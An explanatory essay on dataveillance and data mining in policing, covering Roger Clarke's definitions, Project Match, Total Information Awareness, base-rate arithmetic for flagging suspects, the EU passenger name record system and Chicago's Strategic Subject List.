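# Dataveillance and data mining in policing: how the analysis of ordinary records becomes surveillance

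## What is dataveillance, and how does an ordinary record become a police lead?

Dataveillance is the monitoring of people through the records they leave behind, such as bank statements, phone bills, tax returns, benefit claims and ticket gate logs. It requires only access to records that organisations already keep for their own reasons and a way of searching them, whereas older kinds of surveillance require someone to follow a suspect or listen in on a telephone line. Police forces, tax offices, welfare departments, intelligence agencies, banks and insurers all practise it. Much of the searching is called data mining, which means using computers to look through large stores of data for connections or patterns that a person reading file by file would probably miss.

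"Dataveillance" is a contraction of "data surveillance". Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, coined it in 1986, by his own account in *Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page*, though the Oxford English Dictionary later found two earlier uses that he had not known about. Clarke (1988), in *Information Technology and Dataveillance*, defined it as the systematic use of personal data systems (collections of records about identifiable people) to investigate or monitor people's actions or communications. Scholars of surveillance still cite this definition. Clarke's main point was that watching and listening take a great deal of labour, while computers can search records cheaply, so he expected more organisations to monitor more people.

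Clarke distinguished two kinds of dataveillance. Personal dataveillance is the monitoring of an identified person through records because of an existing, specific concern about them, as when a detective pulls the bank statements of a named fraud suspect. The prior suspicion justifies the search. Mass dataveillance is a search through the records of a whole group, with no prior suspicion of any member, to find individuals worth investigating. Clarke compared it to a police officer interfering with people at random, a power that democracies grant only in special cases such as roadside breath tests.

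An ordinary traffic stop falls between the two. An officer pulls a driver over for speeding, on good grounds, and then runs computer checks to see who owns the car, whether it is stolen and whether the driver has an outstanding arrest warrant. Nothing about speeding suggests car theft. Clarke, who described these checks as becoming standard practice, found their justification "less clear" than that of the stop itself. The obvious reply is that an officer who skipped a ten-second check on a car that was in fact stolen would have to justify the omission.

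### Scattered files and the national data center

Before computers spread through government, scattered records protected people's privacy fairly well. One office held a person's tax return, another her school record, and a third her army file, and nobody could easily combine them.

In April 1965, a committee of American social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported that 20 federal statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on roughly 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes, according to Kraus (2013) in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*. Researchers often could not find out what data existed, although the public had paid for it. The committee asked for a national data center that would preserve the data and make it available to scholars. Edgar Dunn, a consultant the government hired to study the idea, supported it and concluded that linking records to one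 another would matter more than storing them.

Congress reacted badly to the idea of a central data bank. Opening hearings in July 1966, Representative Cornelius Gallagher warned that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets", according to the transcript quoted in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022). His colleague Frank Horton, whom Clarke quotes, made the argument that has lasted best, that fragmentation was a safeguard. Horton said that information about a person was "scattered in little bits and pieces" across places and years and was often impossible to retrieve, and that a central data bank would remove this protection completely.

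The proposers intended the center for research and expected it to give scholars totals or disguised data, not dossiers. Yet Kraus records that their witnesses could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling files on individuals. Poor preparation was probably not the only reason, since poverty researchers and investigators both need to link a person's tax record to her employment record. Gallagher accepted that the planners meant well but worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" over the years. In August 1968 his subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored the technical means of protecting privacy, and the government never built it.

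Fragmentation also had drawbacks, some of them for the people it protected. The opening pages of the 1973 report by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, which advised the US health department, describe the department's wish to link agencies, cut welfare errors and overpayments, and move away from disconnected social services.

By 1988 Clarke thought the defeat of the data center no longer mattered much. He argued that scattered databases work like one central file if there are many personal data systems, each with its own purpose, if telecommunications networks connect them, and if they identify people consistently, so that an operator can tell which records belong together. He judged that the first two conditions were already met. Consistent identification lagged because most organisations identified people by name and birth date or by their own reference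 numbers, though the US social security number was gradually coming into use as a general identifier. Australia's government tried to fill the gap with a national identity scheme, the Australia Card, but withdrew it in 1987 after a public outcry.

Much of that gap has since closed without any such scheme. Clarke (2020), in *Notes for an Interview on Dataveillance*, described how organisations gave one another direct access to their data, how cash machines and public transport began producing records as a by-product, and how mobile phones then produced many more. A phone number or payment card links a person's records across databases more reliably than a name does, though not perfectly, since people share phones and lend cards.

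### How investigators search the records

Clarke catalogued the techniques of dataveillance, and the names are useful because one police search may combine several of them. Record integration brings together everything a single organisation holds on a person. This is difficult when the same customer appears under a maiden name, a business name and a joint account with the spouse listed first. Screening tests each new transaction against fixed rules, such as a tax office's rule that picks out any return with more than eight dependents. Front-end verification checks a transaction against evidence from elsewhere, as when a licensing office looks up a driver's traffic offences before renewing the licence.

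Data matching (Clarke's term is computer matching) merges records about many people from two or more separate databases. It covers a whole category of people, whether or not they have done anything to attract attention. Profiling compares each person with a model built from several factors, which may be chosen by hand, based on experience or prejudice, or derived from past cases. Clarke's example of a derived profile comes from the US tax authority, which used a statistical method on a small random sample of returns to find which visible features went with hidden ones, then predicted which other returns would be worth auditing. He reports that by the mid-1980s federal agencies had profiles of drug dealers, arsonists and likely violent offenders.

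*Computer-Aided Techniques against Public Assistance Fraud* (Fischel and Siegel, 1979), a study for the US Justice Department, distinguishes matching from profiling in much the same way. Matching looks for an inconsistency between two sources, such as a wage that a benefit claimant has not reported. Profiling picks out people who share traits with earlier wrongdoers or bad cases, whether or not their own records conflict.

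### One person's records, from collection to a police stop

Janet Pike, an invented example, is a home-care nurse who drives between patients at night. Someone has broken into four pharmacies in her city, always in the small hours.

The first step is collection. Roadside cameras photograph number plates and software turns the pictures into text, while the vehicle register holds each owner's name, birth date and address. Mistakes can enter at this stage. The software may read an 8 as a B, and Janet moved house in March without telling the registry. Clarke observed that organisations often take care only over particular items, such as invoice amounts.

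The next step is linking, in which a program joins the camera reading to the register and then tries to match the register entry to the police force's own files. The register and the police files share no common number, so the program compares names, birth dates and addresses and ranks the most likely pairs. The police have a file on a different Janet Pike, born in the same year, with a conviction for forging prescriptions, and the program treats the two women as one. It can just as easily split a burglar who has used two spellings of his surname into two people, one of them with a clean record. Few agencies measure how often either mistake happens. Clarke reports that in 1986 Australia's Medicare agency merged several federal files covering everyone in Tasmania and announced a 70 percent hit rate as a good result, without testing how many of those links joined the wrong people. Fischel and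 Siegel noted that matching on social security number, name and birth date produced too many cases for staff to review, and that anyone who meant to cheat could falsify those details.

A police analyst then searches for every car that passed a camera within half a mile of at least three of the pharmacies, within an hour of the break-in there, and gets a list of 140. Any error at this stage comes from the analyst's assumptions that the burglar drove, used the same car each time and took roads with cameras. If the burglar came by bicycle, all 140 drivers are false positives, people whom the search flags wrongly.

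The analyst cannot investigate 140 people, so the software scores them. Suppose it adds points for a drug conviction, for regular night driving and for living near the pharmacies. Janet gets points for another woman's conviction, for her job and for a flat she has left. Her total is high, but it doesn't show how the software reached it. Clarke feared that computer displays and printouts give such judgments an authority that he considered largely spurious.

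Human review ought to catch this. The conviction file includes a photograph, so five minutes with it would clear Janet. Whether anyone checks depends on how long the list is and on whether the analyst treats the score as a reason to look or as a finding. In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare recipients with bank records and found about 600 people whose accounts seemed to exceed the legal limit. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, reported in *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) that about 160 people received notices ending their benefits, and that more than 110 of those notices were based on wrong information. In some cases the social security number was inaccurate, and in others the money was held in trust for burial expenses.

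If review fails to catch a mistake, the police act on it. A patrol officer receives the text "possible burglary suspect" and stops Janet's car at two in the morning. She has drugs in the boot because she is a nurse. The officer is acting reasonably, given that description. Janet explains, her employer confirms it an hour later, and she drives home. The stop creates a new record, and unless somebody marks it as a mistake, the next search through police contacts will bring her up again with one more point.

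The method can still be useful. If the burglar drove, his car is quite likely among the 140, and without the cameras the detectives would have had to consider every car in the city. The list may well be a better starting point than a witness's vague memory of a blue hatchback.

The detectives in the story ran two kinds of search. A subject-based search starts from a known person, number or event and looks for connections. The hunt for cars near the pharmacies was of this kind because it began with four real burglaries. A pattern-based search, such as the scoring, starts from a model of suspicious behaviour and looks for anyone who fits it. Subject-based searches are not always personal dataveillance, which is aimed at somebody already under suspicion. The pharmacy search ran over the records of every driver who passed a camera. But because a subject-based search can start from a known event,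 detectives can check its results against that event, for example by asking whether Janet was at a particular door on a particular night. A pattern-based search can run when no crime has occurred, so a flag may be based only on resemblance to the model. When the people sought are very rare, even a good model will flag mostly innocent people.

### Project Match

In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) applied these steps to a real population in Project Match, which OTA counts as the first major federal computer match. HEW wanted to find federal employees who were drawing Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families, without being entitled to it. Staff first put two files into compatible formats. A program then compared them on an identifier, generally the social security number, and each person who appeared in both became a "hit".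 Finally, someone had to check by hand whether the two records belonged to the same person and whether there was any reason to suspect fraud.

The match compared welfare rolls from 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia with a list of civilian federal employees, which Time magazine put at 1.8 million while the match was still running. (Clarke describes the second list as HEW's own payroll, which is too narrow.) The District of Columbia run alone gave more than 1,700 raw matches. In *Project Match*, a Civil Service Commission memo to federal personnel directors, Jacobson (1977) warned that many of these people would turn out to be entitled to their benefits, and that no one should reveal a name or act on one before a thorough review. The memo's sample form had spaces for part-time and intermittent work and for the date an employee left government service.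 A low-paid part-timer could legitimately appear on both lists, as could someone who had lost a federal job and then applied for welfare. Clarke cites a New York State programme in which timing differences alone made half the matches spurious.

By his account, Project Match produced 33,000 raw hits. A year of investigation narrowed them to 638 cases, about one hit in 50, and prosecutors took up 55, or one in 600. Of 15 cases that a civil liberties group examined, five ended in dismissal, four in guilty pleas to thefts of less than $50 and six in felony convictions. Nobody went to prison, and the fines totaled less than $2,000.

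Those figures do not mean that the match was wrong 98 percent of the time. Time reported that 216 raw hits in a pilot covering HEW's 6,000 Washington employees led to 77 people with no right to welfare and 39 more who were receiving too much, together over half of the hits. By March 1978, according to OTA, the full project had identified 7,100 employees who were possibly ineligible and had generated more information than officials could properly follow up. Some of the fall from 33,000 to 638 must reflect people who had done nothing wrong, and some, perhaps a lot, reflects cases that nobody had time to pursue. Prosecutions are an even poorer measure, because Fischel and Siegel found that prosecutors gave welfare fraud low priority however the evidence came to light. Clarke himself offered the numbers as "anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. They are solid evidence of how much work checking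 takes but weak evidence of how often the computer was right.

The project was also an example of function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. In OTA's account, the Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the employee payroll records had not been collected to detect welfare abuse, and that no probability of wrongdoing attached to any particular person whose record would be handed over. The Commission released its tapes anyway, reasoning that HEW could have obtained the information under the Freedom of Information Act. When officials then asked whether employees should at least be notified, the Justice Department opposed it, arguing that Project Match was "a law enforcement program". The payroll records had become investigative records, though their contents were unchanged. Congress later regulated computer matching in the Computer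 Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains that the act sets the process for matches that concern federal benefits or use federal payroll records.

Most Americans would probably have sided with HEW. In a 1979 survey that OTA cites, 87 percent thought the government was justified in using computers to check welfare rolls against employment records. But over 80 percent of the public also believed that police should need a court order to examine a suspicious person's bank records, so approval seems to have depended a good deal on whose records were being checked and who was checking them.

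The best case for computer matching came from the government's auditors. In *Computer Matching to Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs*, testimony from the General Accounting Office to a Senate subcommittee, Campbell (1982) reported that in the office's experience the benefits "generally far outweigh" the cost. In 1976 the office compared payments under Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little income, with payments from the Veterans Administration and the Railroad Retirement Board, and found more than $60 million a year in wrong payments. This is a serious result, but the conditions were favourable. A payment from one agency was itself the income that the other agency needed to know about, so much less depended on interpretation. Campbell admitted that the cost of checking hits by hand was the hardest to assess. Across the federal matches for which the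 Office of Technology Assessment could get figures, between 0.1 percent and 100 percent of hits proved accurate, a range so wide that an average would mean very little.

Clarke rejected the idea that surveillance is evil in itself, and he thought few people would object to watching those reasonably suspected of terrorism or organised violent crime. He demanded that organisations justify dataveillance every time by weighing its harms against benefits they had assessed rather than assumed, and that governments forbid some uses outright. He has since called Robodebt, an Australian data-matching project that ran from 2014 to 2023, a "particularly vicious assault" on the country's poorer people. The White House budget office had once required part of what Clarke wanted. Its 1979 guidelines made agencies carry out a cost-benefit analysis before each match, but it dropped the rule in 1982. OTA later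 surveyed 37 parts of the federal government that ran matches and found that three had done such an analysis beforehand.

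## Can data mining find people who intend to commit a crime?

An agency trying to stop an attack before it happens has no crime to start from and often no suspect, so it is left with pattern-based search. The best-known attempt to build such a search was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a research programme that the US Defense Department launched after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress shut down in 2003.

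### Total Information Awareness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Defense Department's more speculative research, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter in January 2002. Poindexter had brought the idea to DARPA after September 11. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser, and an appeals court had overturned his conviction for lying to Congress.

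In a conference speech, *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, Poindexter (2002) compared finding people who plan an attack to hunting submarines in an ocean of noise. He reasoned that such people must engage in transactions and so "will leave signatures in this information space". That November Edward Aldridge, the undersecretary who had approved the project, told reporters that the software would connect events such as arrests with transactions such as those involving passports, visas, work permits, driver's licences, credit cards, airline tickets, rental cars, and purchases of guns and chemicals (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2002). When a reporter asked whether every telephone call would go into the database too, Aldridge said, "Hypothetically, yes."

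The fullest account of the method is in the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine attacks on the United States, drawing on past attacks and on guesses about how terrorists might adapt. For each one, the team would work out the necessary preparations and the transactions they would require, such as flights to look over a target, fees for specialised training or the purchase of bomb materials. Analysts would then search for that combination of transactions in any database the government could lawfully use. The department insisted that it would look only for patterns that matched a predicted attack, not for unusual behaviour in itself. At least on paper, a match would not lead straight to police action. Groups of analysts would first debate competing explanations and ask for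 new intelligence to confirm or refute them.

DARPA planned to test the tools on intelligence that the government already held and on billions of simulated transactions in which a red team had hidden a fake plot. Nine military and intelligence bodies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), joined an experimental network. The Defense Department called early results in filtering foreign intelligence very impressive, but it classified the details. It acknowledged that DARPA had only just begun testing the harder task, finding a few telling purchases among everybody's purchases without too many false alarms, and had no results to report.

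Most of the public argument concerned privacy, and it began with a *New York Times* column by William Safire, "You Are a Suspect", which warned of a computerised dossier on every American. Aldridge answered that DARPA was only building a tool, and that any agency that later used it would face the same legal limits as before. Poindexter's office was also paying for research into privacy technology. In May 2003 DARPA changed "Total" in the programme's name to "Terrorism", explaining that the old name had suggested dossiers on citizens. Poindexter later wrote that the programme had never been meant for surveillance of Americans. *Poindexter's Recent Op-Ed Reflects Inconsistencies in Statements regarding Total Information Awareness (TIA)*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, contrasts that claim with earlier official statements. Aldridge's remarks at the 2002 briefing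 support the critics. When a reporter asked whether the effort was directed more at foreigners entering the country, he said no, it was directed at transactions, whoever made them.

In February 2003 Congress barred the department from deploying TIA without congressional approval. Senators then learned that the same office was planning an online market in which people would bet on future terrorist strikes. Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's chief opponent, said this gave him another incentive to end it, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The House would have let funding for research continue under the existing restriction, according to CBS News, but Senate negotiators insisted on cutting all of it and prevailed. The clause that ended the funding, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658,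 Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), exempted counterterrorism tools that agencies would use overseas or only against people who were not US citizens.

Some of the programme's defenders thought it was foolish to settle the matter by cutting its funding. In *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003) wanted Congress to control deployment but let the research finish, and called the cut "a Luddite response to fear". They had a point, since Congress never found out whether the idea worked. The Defense Department's own auditors, in the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), thought the technology could prove valuable and did not conclude that anyone had violated privacy, but they faulted DARPA for skipping a privacy impact assessment.

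Parts of TIA survived under the exception. Shane Harris, a reporter for the *National Journal*, said in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that a research office at NSA headquarters had taken over the prototype and renamed it Basketball, and that a related set of analysis tools became Topsail. The contractors stayed the same. Harris could not establish whether the NSA had used any of these tools on Americans' calls and emails.

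### The base-rate problem

Suppose TIA had worked rather well in a country of 200 million adults, 1,000 of whom were planning an attack. The base rate, which is the share of the searched population that belongs to the group being sought, would be 1 in 200,000. Suppose a search of everyone's records flagged 90 percent of the plotters (its hit rate) and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). Nobody has shown that any search for terrorists performs this well.

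The search finds 900 plotters and misses 100. It also flags 1 percent of the other 199,999,000 people, or 1,999,990 innocent people. That is about 2,222 innocent people for every plotter flagged, so a flagged person has a 0.045 percent chance of being a plotter.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer in general form. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. In a population of N people there are bN plotters, of whom the search flags hbN. There are (1 − b)N others, of whom it flags f(1 − b)N. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

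P(plotter, given a flag) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Dividing the plotters on the list by the innocent people on it gives a shorter version in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (h / f)

Here h/f is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90, so a flag from this search multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 199,999, so the flag raises them only to about 1 to 2,222.

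The table below changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,999,990 | 2,222 |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 1,000 | 1,999,990 | 2,000 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 900 | 199,999 | 222 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 900 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 20,000 plotters instead of 1,000 | 18,000 | 1,999,800 | 111 |
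| 10 plotters instead of 1,000 | 9 | 2,000,000 | 222,222 |
| Search covers only 100,000 people, 100 of them plotters | 90 | 999 | 11 |

Even a perfect hit rate would barely reduce the number of innocent people flagged per plotter. That number falls in direct proportion to the false-alarm rate, which would have to drop to about 1 in 222,000 to reach one innocent person per plotter. The row with 20,000 plotters has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and even extremely high estimates of the number of potential terrorists in the United States are lower than that, according to Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*. The ratio is much better in the last row, but an agency can search such a group only if it already has intelligence on where to look.

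Whether 2,222 false alarms for each plotter found is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. Checking 2 million people for an hour each would take 1,000 full-time staff about a year. A government facing 1,000 plotters might well think this worthwhile. But an hour with someone's records will seldom show whether they intend to kill, and if there are only 10 plotters, the staff would find 9 of them at best for the same year of work.

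### Too few attacks to learn from

The 90 percent and 1 percent in the example are assumptions. A real search would need real rates, and it is hard to see where they could come from. This is the main argument of *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006). Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM who worked on linking records, and Jim Harper directed information policy at the libertarian Cato Institute.

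Jonas and Harper start with areas where prediction works, such as credit card fraud. Companies that detect this fraud build their models from many thousands of known cases every year, so they can learn which purchases come before a fraud and which only look odd. When they flag a payment, they can check with the cardholder. Jonas and Harper point out that terrorism produces only one or two major incidents every few years, each with its own plan and method. A statistical model therefore has nothing to learn from, and there are too few later cases to test it.

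Errors also have more serious consequences in counterterrorism than in marketing. In direct marketing, which Jonas and Harper consider the heaviest user of these methods, more than 90 percent of the people a model selects still do not buy. The seller loses perhaps a dollar on each of them, and the recipient throws away a leaflet. A false alarm about terrorism can lead to surveillance or a place on a screening list.

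Jonas and Harper argue that an agency without past cases should not treat anything unusual as a lead, because everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist could defeat such a search by behaving as normally as possible. TIA's planners had also rejected that approach. They turned instead to a red team, which can write down a pattern for an attack that has never happened. This answers the claim that no patterns exist, but nobody can say what share of future plots an imagined pattern would catch, or how many pilots, chemists and tourists would also match it. The Department of Defense admitted to Congress that it would seldom know the truth it needed to measure TIA, because a plot becomes certain only after the fact. It had set a target of patterns that covered 90 percent of known past attacks by foreign terrorists, but a team that has studied those attacks can write patterns to fit them.

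Jonas and Harper's best example of hindsight comes from a book by the *Washington Post* reporter Robert O'Harrow. Days after September 11, Hank Asher, who owned a data broker (a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it), searched his records for people with traits he thought might suggest terrorist links, including ethnicity and religion. His final list had 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper correctly call this a false-positive rate above 99 percent, but the list was still far better than chance. With 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million people, the base rate was about 1 in 15 million. On Asher's list it was 1 in 240, some 60,000 times higher, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. Jonas and Harper's other objection, that Asher chose his criteria when the whole country already knew who had attacked it and how, is much stronger. In August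 2001 he would have had no reason to choose them, and even with hindsight he missed 14 of the 19 hijackers.

They recommend subject-based search instead, which starts from known suspects. The CIA had known of Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 11 hijackers, since a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The government put both on a watchlist on August 24, 2001. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. He had booked his ticket with the same address and Visa card as another hijacker, and others shared flats, phone numbers and a frequent flyer account.

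This argument also benefits from hindsight. Shared addresses are common, and these stand out because everyone now knows who lived there. Jonas and Harper concede that it is easy after the event to say that investigators could have caught all 19. Still, two of the names were on a list 18 days before the attack, so investigators had somewhere to start the search they describe.

Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reached much the same view. It wrote in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that identifying terrorists automatically, by data mining or any other known method, was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee explained that fraud detection runs on well-structured databases and improves through constant use. Terrorists try to hide what they are doing,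 with code words and several identities, and the data are often poor. Linking a good database to a bad one tends to produce bad data. The committee also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use. It wanted agencies to evaluate each one before deploying it, using synthetic data for research and small field trials before general use.

The committee still expected that gathering and analysing records could play a major part in preventing attacks, as it does with other crimes. It distinguished between examining the dealings of specific people of interest and identifying new suspects by their behaviour. Some experts thought that even this conceded too much to the sceptics. In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) replied directly to Jonas and Harper, arguing that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that well-designed technology and policy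 can reconcile them with privacy.

### Searching in several passes

The best technical reply to the base-rate argument came from Jensen and two co-authors, before either of those sceptical publications. All three were computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, and DARPA paid for some of their research through a programme that fed into TIA. They described their paper as neither a defence nor a critique of any particular system. They argued that critics had been attacking a crude design in which a program judges each person only once, in isolation, with a yes or no answer.

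Jensen and colleagues found a mistake in a warning to Congress from the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists. The committee had said that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could wrongly flag up to 3 million citizens a year if it ran every month. That figure assumes the system wrongly flags different people each month. But a system that wrongly flags an aid worker in March will probably flag her again in April, so Jensen and colleagues judged that the annual figure could be as much as ten times too high.

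Their own design differs from the crude one in three ways. It gives every person a score instead of a yes or no, so investigators can start at the top and choose where to stop. It uses relationships, such as calls, payments and shared addresses. It also makes more than one pass through the data, so a later pass can correct an earlier one.

One simulation tested two-pass screening on an artificial population of 1,000 groups of five people, the size of most of the September 11 hijacking teams. In 2 percent of the groups everyone was a plotter, and in the rest everyone was innocent. The first pass gave each person a random score, with the plotters' average set 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, so the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Each person had four outgoing links, on average half of them to members of their own group. The second pass replaced each person's score with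 the average of that score and the scores of everyone linked to them. This usually lowered the score of an innocent person who had scored unusually high, because their contacts had low scores, and raised the score of a plotter who had scored low, because their contacts had high ones. The second pass separated plotters from innocent people better than the first at every possible cut-off score.

Averaging the scores of linked people can greatly reduce false alarms. In the ideal case, each group of five links only to itself and all its members link to one another. Averaging five independent scores then divides their random spread by the square root of five, which widens the gap between plotters and others from 1.5 to about 3.35 standard deviations. A cut-off that catches 90 percent of plotters would flag 41 percent of innocent people using individual scores and about 1.9 percent using the averages.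 In a country of 200 million, that would still be 3.8 million people.

The example from the base-rate table is a fairer test of the idea because its first pass is much better. That pass left 900 plotters and 1,999,990 innocent people. Suppose a second pass examines different evidence about them, perhaps their calls and money transfers, with the same 90 percent hit rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate. If its errors are independent of those in the first pass, it keeps 810 plotters and about 20,000 innocent people, or 25 innocent people for each plotter. A third pass of the same quality would leave 729 plotters and only 200 innocent people. Each such pass multiplies the odds that a remaining person is a plotter by 90. The base-rate argument therefore shows how much independent evidence the searchers would need, not that the search is impossible.

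The weak point, as Jensen and his colleagues admitted, is the assumption that the two passes make independent errors. Volunteers for a medical charity, for example, might fly to a war zone, wire money there, buy chemicals for a clinic and call one another often. A first pass that scores travel, money and chemicals will give them all high scores, and a second pass that averages each volunteer's score with her friends' scores will repeat the mistake. If overlaps like this cause the second pass to flag 30 percent of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 1 percent, the list will contain about 600,000 innocent people, or 741 for each plotter.

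The simulation also leaves out most of the base-rate problem. One person in 50 was a plotter, a share 4,000 times as high as in the example. The classifier's score was its performance averaged over every possible cut-off, a measure that ignores the base rate. This is reasonable for comparing two methods. But an agency looking for a few plotters among millions can act on only the very top of the ranking, and the average is a poor guide to performance there.

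They listed other limits themselves. The method gives almost no advantage against someone who acts alone. Plotters who know about it can stop calling one another, use false identities or deliberately create misleading links. It also needs data in which plotters deal mostly with other plotters.

Jensen and colleagues also responded to privacy critics, who had assumed that the system must hold everything about everyone. They proposed collecting only basic facts on the whole population, then gathering relationship data on the 2 percent with the highest scores and the people linked to them. This worked less well than full access, but it needed the complete records of only about 10 percent of the population. If that proportion held in a country of 200 million, the system would need complete records on 20 million people, nearly all of them selected only because they knew or resembled someone else.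 Jensen and colleagues compared the process to detectives following phone calls and payments. The two are similar, except that a detective normally starts from a crime or a suspect and this process starts from a score.

### Air passengers in the European Union

One large system in daily use compares ordinary travellers' records with police data. When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) that includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details and means of payment. Under the EU's PNR Directive, which member states had to write into national law by May 2018, airlines send these records for flights into and out of the Union to a national office called the passenger information unit.

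The unit's software searches for known names by checking each record against police databases, such as lists of wanted people. It also runs a pattern-based search, which checks the record against criteria that officials have set beforehand, such as a combination of route, payment and booking time that they associate with drug couriers. A person must then review every match individually, and the units may not process data that reveal matters such as race, religion, political opinions or health, according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*.

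The review step produces a count of false alarms, which TIA never had. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the system, and the case reached the EU's highest court as C-817/19. In its 2022 judgment, the Court cited the European Commission's figures for 2018 and 2019. They show that the automated check wrongly identified five out of six of the people it picked out, as EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, considers this ample proof that the method is unsuitable.

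The ratio of five wrong matches for each right one is hundreds of times lower than the 2,222 in the worked example, but the two measure different things. Officials who examine six records to find one correct match waste little time, but a correct match shows only that the record fit a police entry or a set of criteria, not that the traveller was planning anything. The figure also covers both comparisons at once, so a fairly accurate check against wanted lists could hide a poor pattern search. The hit rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many serious criminals flew without setting off a match.

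Governments say the system's results justify it. In a 2020 review, the Commission judged collecting the data necessary and proportionate, citing "tangible results" that member states had reported. A critical account of that review, *European Commission finds shortcomings in the implementation of the Passenger Name Record* (2020), objects that outsiders cannot verify those results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because smugglers could avoid detection if they knew which bookings attract attention. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from weighing the arrests against the false matches.

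The Court let the system stand but limited it. Member states may apply it to flights within the EU only when they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, according to the press release for the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The judges also reduced the time that units may keep ordinary passengers' records from five years to six months, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains.

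In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that passenger information units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention and review. The Passenger Name Record Directive refers to criteria that officials set in advance, and a model that changes its own criteria does not fit that description. The court was also concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewing official cannot check the reason and the passenger cannot effectively contest it in court.

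Fraud detection is accurate in large part because it constantly learns from new cases. The ruling bars fully automatic learning of this kind for air passengers, though officials can still revise the criteria themselves, more slowly. The loss of accuracy is probably small for terrorism, where there are few cases to learn from, and larger for drug smuggling, where border police make enough arrests to train a model.

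The 2018 and 2019 figures come from the system's first two years, and some of the errors may have occurred because booking records often lack the details that distinguish people with the same name. Airlines have no commercial reason to collect a full set. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/13* (2025) requires airlines to send the units advance passenger information, the identity details from a passport or identity card, along with the bookings. If mistaken identity caused most of the false matches, their share should fall well below five in six once those details arrive. According to its page *Passenger name record (PNR)*, the Commission is now evaluating the directive, and it could check whether this happens.

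## Have police lists of likely offenders worked?

Several American police forces have used arrest records to list the people they think are most likely to be involved in future crime, a method called person-based predictive policing. Murder is rare, but police have many past cases to learn from, which the planners of Total Information Awareness lacked. Chicago, for example, had 405 homicides in the year to March 2014. The best-documented list is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police used in successive versions from 2013 to 2019.

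### How Chicago built the list

The idea came from research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos and others, who found that homicide victims tend to belong to the same networks of people police have arrested together. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes how researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology used a federal grant to turn this finding into a score.

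The first version counted only a person's links to homicide victims. If police had arrested Marcus with Dean, and somebody later killed Dean, Marcus had a first-degree link. If police had arrested Marcus with Luis, and Luis with Dean, Marcus had a second-degree link. The program added up the links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which each extra link raised the risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the curve produced odds of dying thousands of times those of the general public. The researchers attributed this largely to the shape of the curve and capped the score at "500+". The model estimated only the chance that somebody would kill Marcus, not the chance that he would kill somebody.

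Staff at police headquarters then reviewed the ranking. They had planned to give each of the 22 districts its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone who scored 500 or above, but they also used their own intelligence information and left some high scorers out. On March 26, 2013, they issued a list of 426 names.

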